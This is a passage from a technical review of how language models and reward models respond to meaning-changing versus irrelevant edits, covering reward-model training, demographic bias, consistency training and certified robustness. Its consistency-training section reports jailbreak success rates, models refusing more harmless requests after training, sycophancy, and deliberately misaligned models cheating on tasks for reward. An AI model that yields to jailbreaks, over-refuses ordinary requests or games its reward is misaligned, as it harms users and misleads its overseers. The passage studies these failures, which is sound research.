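The gain on RewardBench is some evidence that Crome reacts better to content. Most of it came from safety, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, and reasoning, where it rose from 85.9% to 94.4%. The results were less consistent on the harder chat questions, where the worse answer often looks better on the surface. Crome's accuracy there was 1.3 points higher than RRM's in the version above but 3.3 points lower when the model scored each answer separately. Unlike the pairs in a contrast set, RewardBench's paired answers also usually differ in many ways, so a high score doesn't show that the model would detect one altered number.

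Srivastava and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to test their effect. Training on preference pairs without any ties did worse than every version with ties. The unrelated-question ties gave the best result on RewardBench, while the ties that matched content and kept style gave the best result on reWordBench, as one would expect if they teach more about style. The researchers report no run with ties alone, so the experiment can't show whether such training would have made the model less sensitive to errors.

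They also used Crome to choose among 32 answers from Gemma-2-9B to each of 2,985 prompts. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's 45% of the time, preferred RRM's 22% of the time and otherwise called a tie. On harmful prompts, the answers Crome chose complied 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for those chosen by the ordinary reward model. They did not train a language model on Crome's scores, which would be a harder test of any remaining weakness.

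Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that producing the pairs takes many calls to a language model, that Crome may not handle unfamiliar kinds of misleading style, and that the rewrites are imperfect. One imperfect rewrite is in the global-warming example, where the preferred answer says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, which leads to warming. Gemini's less concise version repeats this, then adds that without trees the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming". The edit was meant to add padding, but it also added a contradiction, and the automatic check passed the rewrite.

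The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of style features, so a developer would not need to list them all. But the proof assumes that changing a quality never changes the style. In practice it can, which is why the method includes the unrelated-question ties.

### Down-weighting pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses only label-preserving edits. Fixed rules produce several versions of each preferred answer, for example by removing headings, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. A version counts as valid if it shares enough words with the original, and for mathematics and code it must also keep every number.

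During training, the method checks how much these edits disturb the reward model. Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and mₖ the same difference after edit k. The sensitivity s is the average of |m − mₖ|, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the rejected answer win. The pair then counts in training with weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the edits reduce the difference from 1.5 to 1.1 on average and never reverse the preference, s is 0.4 and the pair has a weight of 0.6. The weights have to be recomputed as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, the reward model did worse than it did with no weights.

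Their main benchmark, RM-Bench, partly checks whether the model still reacts to content. Each item compares a better answer with a worse one. The better answer has the more polished style in the easy items, the same style as the worse answer in the normal items, and the plainer style in the hard items.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
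| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

The rise on normal items suggests that DynaCF did not make the models less responsive to content, since a model can't use style to answer those items. That is evidence against a general trade-off, though DynaCF never trains a model to give two texts the same score and only reduces the influence of some training pairs. The hard items remain a problem, since the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance, which is 50%.

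Liu and colleagues also tried adding the edited answers as extra preference pairs, each labelled better than the rejected answer. This lowered the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, still above the 69.0% from ordinary training. They concede that some edits may remove useful information. A good reward model should give those edited answers a lower score, but DynaCF would treat that correct reaction as a fault.

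### Reinforcement learning and demographic cues

Reward models also react to irrelevant details in the question. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race (black or white) or gender (female or male) they mention. They judged that the response should stay the same for 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and should change for 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the response could reasonably change or stay the same.

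A small Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. On pairs where the response should stay the same, training made responses more helpful but increased the differences between groups.

To find out why, they took responses that mentioned no one's race or gender and scored each under both versions of its prompt. The reward model gave the same text about 0.24 points more when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. This constant preference can't affect GRPO, which compares only responses to the same prompt. But a response also scored higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model therefore favoured responses tailored to the group, and GRPO trained the language model to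 write them.

Their best correction compares responses from both arms of a pair under one prompt. Let x be the prompt about a woman and x′ the one about a man, with responses y and y′. A program, τ, swaps words such as "he" and "she" in a response. The training reduces

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where r is the reward and E an average over responses. The first half asks whether the advice given to the man, reworded for a woman, would score as well as the advice she actually received. The constant preference cancels, because both scores in each half use the same prompt. Making the model's word-by-word predictions match across the two prompts worked less well. A model trained that way told a white user that race has no bearing on saving, but sent a black user to Black-led institutions and offered "data to inspire you".

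The correction slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it. Under a group's prompt, responses written for that group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than responses swapped in from the other group. Language models judging the responses gave this method the highest marks, but each judge saw one response at a time and had to infer the other. The judges' agreement beyond chance was also only fair.

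A further experiment tested whether the model still changes its response when it should, which the main experiment had not. The model was trained on a mixture of prompts, with the correction applied only to pairs whose responses should match. On pairs whose responses should differ, the judges' scores stayed close to their starting level with the correction but fell under ordinary GRPO. However, the corrected model was less accurate than the ordinary GRPO model on multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, and the average difference between groups on DiscrimEval ended as large as without the correction.

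Of these studies, this one comes closest to training a language model on both kinds of edit. But for pairs whose responses should differ, the model received only the ordinary reward, and nothing required the two responses to differ. All the training and test pairs also used the same two contrasts, black or white and female or male.

### Teaching a model to ignore cues

Consistency training needs no reward model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with a copy that adds an irrelevant cue, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer or a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety rules). The model answers the clean prompt, and they then train it to give the same answer to the copy. In a variant, they instead train the model's internal activations on the copy to match those on the clean prompt, over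 the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Both methods made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess, and accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions held steady or rose. The effect on jailbreaks was larger. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

For refusals, Irpan and colleagues did check the opposite failure, using XSTest and a similar set of harmless requests that look harmful.

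| Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |

Matching activations had almost no effect on harmless requests, but matching answers made the model refuse substantially more of them. The training data help to explain this, since they contained only cases where the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the jailbreak. Every target was therefore a refusal, and a model that refused everything would have fitted the data perfectly. Irpan and colleagues note that milder settings did less damage, and they expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers would fix the problem, though they did not test this.

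The experiments on users' guesses have a similar gap. The guess was always wrong in both training and testing, so a model could do well by distrusting every suggestion. Nobody checked whether it would still use a correct remark, such as a note that a dose in the question was in milligrams. Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much, and that the training might harm attention to detail more than their tests showed.

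Consistency training can also preserve a model's existing behavior, including its faults. Irpan and colleagues selected jailbreak prompts whose clean versions the model already handled safely. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods, including both of the above, to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The models generally cheated less on tasks to earn reward, but they agreed more often with users' wrong answers. Some had learned to judge restaurant reviews partly by whether they mentioned "ambiance", and consistency training barely changed this.

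### Whether the lesson carries over to new edits

None of these studies trains a general language model on both kinds of edit and then tests it on types of edit that were absent from training. Crome comes close, but it is a reward model, and the only new types of edit in its tests were harmless ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that resistance to one kind of attack sometimes carried over to another, but that training teaches models to ignore cues rather than to notice changes.

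Some evidence suggests that language models already hold the information such training would need. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to learn coordinates that separate edits that keep the meaning from edits that change it. The coordinates also worked overall on 210 pairs from outside the training data, including one where "hunting" became "sleeping" in a request about domestic cats. They worked less well when the edit swapped one entity for another, which in a contract could change who has to pay.

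## What a robustness certificate proves and what it cannot

Tests on edited texts can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because even a short text has too many edited versions to try. A robustness certificate does rule them out, for one text at a time. It is a proof that a classifier f gives the same answer throughout a stated region B around the original text x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

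The oracle O does not appear in this statement, so the answer can stay the same across the region and still be wrong, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a certified digit classifier. The choice of region matters just as much for text, and the two main ways of building a certificate allow different regions.

### Pushing a box through the network

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word a short list of similar words that may replace it. An attacker may swap every word at once, so the median IMDb film review has about 10³¹ versions. A technique called interval bound propagation covers them all together:

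1. For each position in a word's embedding, find the smallest and largest value among the word and its permitted replacements. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted word.
2. For each unit in the next layer, calculate the lowest and highest value that any point in the box could produce.
3. Repeat this for every layer, starting from the ranges of the layer before.
4. If the correct label stays ahead over the whole final range, no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer.

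In the invented example below, the review is one word, and each word has two numbers, a and b. The network classifies the review as positive if 2a − b is above zero.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| better | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| finest | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| The whole box | 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.9 |

The lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the certificate holds. No real word scores below 0.9, but the bound is lower because the box also contains points that match no word. This gap tends to grow from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify a classifier that is robust.

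Jia and colleagues reduce the slack by adding the worst loss that the box allows to the ordinary training loss. When they searched for word swaps that would fool the classifiers, those trained this way still classified 75% of IMDb reviews correctly, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on copies with swapped words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, from the same year, applied the technique to single characters as well as words.

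The networks were small. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out that the box can't represent insertions or deletions, because they change a text's length and the box has a fixed number of words.

### Taking a vote over altered copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure. It makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If an edit affects only a small share of the copies and the most common label leads by a wide enough margin, the edit can't change the result.

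*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced the synonym method whose side effects Chen and colleagues later measured. The method makes copies of a text, replacing every word in each copy at random with one of up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have mostly the same related words, so swapping one for the other barely changes the mix of copies. With BERT, the method classified 87.35% of IMDb reviews correctly and certified that no combination of listed synonyms would change those results. Ordinary BERT correctly classified about 91% of unedited reviews but only 20.1% under attack.

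Ye and colleagues find the related words by following chains of synonyms and keeping the K closest words. If a chain links fewer than K words, they all share one set, and the vote gives the same result whichever of them appears in the text. If such a chain ran from "must" through "should" and "could" to "may", the result would be the same for a duty and an option. Accuracy also falls if K is too large. With a small network, raising K from 20 to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. At K = 1,000, ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5% and certified accuracy fell to 65.1%.

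Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cover insertions, deletions and substitutions by making copies in which each word has a probability p of being deleted. Let μ₁ be the winning label's share of the vote and μ₂ the runner-up's, and suppose an attacker replaces r words. In a share pʳ of the copies, all the replaced words disappear, so the original text would have produced the same copies. Only the other 1 − pʳ can change label, so each label's share moves by at most 1 − pʳ. The winner can't fall behind if μ₁ − μ₂ is at least 2(1 − pʳ). Solving for r and rounding down gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

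r = ⌊log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2)⌋

The same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. For example, if p is 0.9 and the vote is 95% to 5%, then log₀.₉(0.55) is 5.67 and the guarantee covers five edits. With a unanimous vote, it would cover only six. Raising p to 0.95 would increase that limit to 13, but the classifier would receive only one word in twenty.

The shares are estimates. CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to bound the shares, which gives 95% confidence in the certificate. The table shows its results with RoBERTa.

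| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

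Longer texts usually tolerate more deletion. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that long texts all keep roughly the same number of words. For example, if a 230-word text loses 90% of its words and keeps 23, a 1,000-word text would lose 97.7%. The method increased the average certified radius by more than 50%, with accuracy at most 2% below that of earlier smoothing methods.

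AdaptDel also increased the median number of texts inside a certified region by a factor of up to 10³⁰. This increase is less useful than it looks because most of those texts are nonsense. For example, replacing just one word of a 230-word review with any entry from RoBERTa's vocabulary gives about 11.6 million possible texts, few of which anyone would write.

### Regions that contain the opposite meaning

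Suppose a classifier is given "The tenant may not sublet" and correctly answers no to the question "May the tenant sublet?". A certificate of radius one guarantees that its answer stays the same after any one word is deleted or replaced. The classifier must therefore also answer no, incorrectly, for "The tenant may sublet" and "The tenant may now sublet". A classifier that answers correctly for all three sentences can't have a valid certificate of radius one here, so a larger certified radius can be a sign that a classifier misses changes in meaning.

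Deletion smoothing also makes it hard for the classifier to read the sentence correctly. At a deletion rate of 90%, "not" remains in only a tenth of the copies, so removing it can change each label's share of the vote by at most 10 points. To answer correctly both with and without "not", the classifier would need a nearly tied vote in both cases, with each label getting between 40% and 60%. Most copies of this five-word sentence would also contain at most one word.

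Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They suggest that accuracy fell most on film reviews because a review's verdict can depend on a single word such as "not". The *AdaptDel* paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. Edit distance is a better surrogate in spam detection, where one word rarely decides the label.

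A curated synonym list avoids the problem with "not", because the attacker can't delete words and the list can leave out "now" as a replacement. But the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the listed swaps preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues built their list from word vectors adjusted to keep opposites apart, and used a language model to remove implausible swaps. In earlier work, people had judged that similar swaps preserved the label, but nobody can check 10³¹ combinations.

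The list of allowed substitutions also has to suit the task. Jia and colleagues give the example of replacing "best" with "better" in a film review, which is harmless unless the question is whether the film is the director's best. For contracts, a lawyer could approve "must" as a replacement for "shall" and leave out "may".

Regions of embeddings are harder to inspect than lists. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied a classifier meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. They embed a question and several rewordings, enclose the embeddings in a box, and verify that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. A language model reworded one question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about being human. If a verified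 box contains both, the classifier is guaranteed to be wrong about one of them. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer real sentences, so Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how many unseen rewordings a box captures and how often it includes sentences with a different meaning.

The mismatch is clearest in arithmetic. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average certified radius of 1.16 words for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. It makes its random copies with synonyms, but its theorem covers any replacement word, such as "58" for "48". If the correct answer depends on that number, a valid certificate of radius one would mean that the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

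### Proving that a model reacts

Some researchers have tried to prove the opposite property, that a model doesn't ignore what it reads. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) did this for natural language inference. They required that deleting words from the first sentence should never make the model more confident in its original answer ŷ:

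P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x

Models often break this rule. In one example, a model predicted with 86.4% confidence that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implied that a boy dressed in blue was holding a toy. Deleting parts of the first sentence raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the SNLI test pairs, one could delete at least 78% of the first sentence without lowering the model's confidence.

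The proof covers the decomposable attention model, a small network from 2016 that compares the words of two sentences. Deleting a word shifts more of the network's attention to the remaining words. Welbl and colleagues calculated this effect exactly for single deletions, extended the resulting ranges of values to cover any number of deletions, and propagated these ranges through the later layers. They also trained networks to satisfy the rule.

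| Data | Training | Accuracy | Correct and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% |
| SNLI | With interval bounds | 75.5% | 18.4% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 60.0% | 7.8% |
| MNLI | With interval bounds | 45.0% | 17.4% |

The low verified rates mostly reflect real violations of the rule rather than loose interval bounds. On short SNLI sentences, where exhaustive search was possible, the model trained with interval bounds was correct and satisfied the rule on 20.7% of the pairs, and the method verified 19.3%. Verifying 300 pairs took 3 seconds, while a limited exhaustive search took almost 13 hours.

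But a program can ignore its input and still satisfy the rule that deleting words must not raise its confidence. Suppose it always gives "entailment" a probability of 40% and each of the other two labels 30%. Its confidence never changes, so it passes on every pair. On SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, it would be right about a third of the time, and its score for correct and verified answers would be well above 18.4%. The rule never requires a model to change its answer, even when the deleted word is "not".

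The rule can also be wrong. Deleting "somewhat" from "she was somewhat pleased" should make a reader more confident that she was pleased. Welbl and colleagues mention such exceptions and consider them rare in their data. They chose a weak rule because people disagree about how much a model's confidence should change when a word is deleted.

A full guarantee of correct sensitivity would have to be

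f(x′) = O(x′) for every x′ in B(x)

Proving that a model answers correctly throughout a region of texts requires the correct answer for every text in the region. A proof of invariance doesn't require these separate answers, because it assumes that one answer fits every text. For unrestricted language, supplying the answers means solving the task first, the same obstacle that prevents a perfect distance measure. It is easier when a program can already compute the answers, as with the tax rules translated into Prolog for SARA.

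Testing every case can also prove robustness on a narrow template. Take the sentence "The Supplier [verb] deliver within [n] days", where the verb is "shall", "must", "may" or "need not" and n runs from 1 to 365. The Supplier is obliged to deliver within 30 days exactly when the verb is "shall" or "must" and n is at most 30. There are only 1,460 such sentences, so a developer can test the model on all of them. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, 1,460 correct answers prove that it handles this template, whatever the model's size. The proof doesn't cover the same sentences inside a longer contract.

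### Larger models and free text

Researchers now apply smoothing to much larger classifiers than RoBERTa, but the guarantees are less secure. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three mixture-of-experts language models with 14 to 42 billion parameters. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Two earlier smoothing methods certified 86% to 96% of 100 sentences from film reviews. Attacks then found counterexamples inside the certified region for 33% to 39% of those certificates.

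Wang and colleagues blame the router, since an edit can send tokens to different experts. But the voting argument holds regardless of what happens inside the classifier, so a router alone can't invalidate it. A more likely cause is a shortcut in the calculation. These methods reduce the largest possible shift in the vote by a factor estimated from samples, although the true factor also depends on the unknown edited text. The experiments masked only a fifth of the words, so a changed word remained visible in about 80% of the copies, and without the estimated factor even a unanimous vote could not have certified a single edit.

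CertMoE first bounds which experts an edited text could activate, then certifies the vote with only those experts available. Attacks broke at most 12% of its certificates on the same sentences, and they broke none for one of the three models. But it certified only 22% to 64% of the sentences and took about twice as long. It also relies on estimated factors, so part of the improvement may come from issuing fewer certificates.

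These methods all certify a choice from a list of labels or, in CluCERT's case, the answer to an arithmetic problem. Certifying free text requires a definition of "the same answer", because two replies can differ in wording but agree in meaning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses the strictest definition, which is that no token changes, but its guarantee covers tampering with the training data, not edits to the prompt.

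*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead calculates a high-confidence upper limit on the expected risk that a model's output is unsafe. An expected risk is an average, so a low limit still allows failures on individual prompts. The limit also doesn't establish whether a model's advice to a tenant would change if "not" were deleted from the lease.
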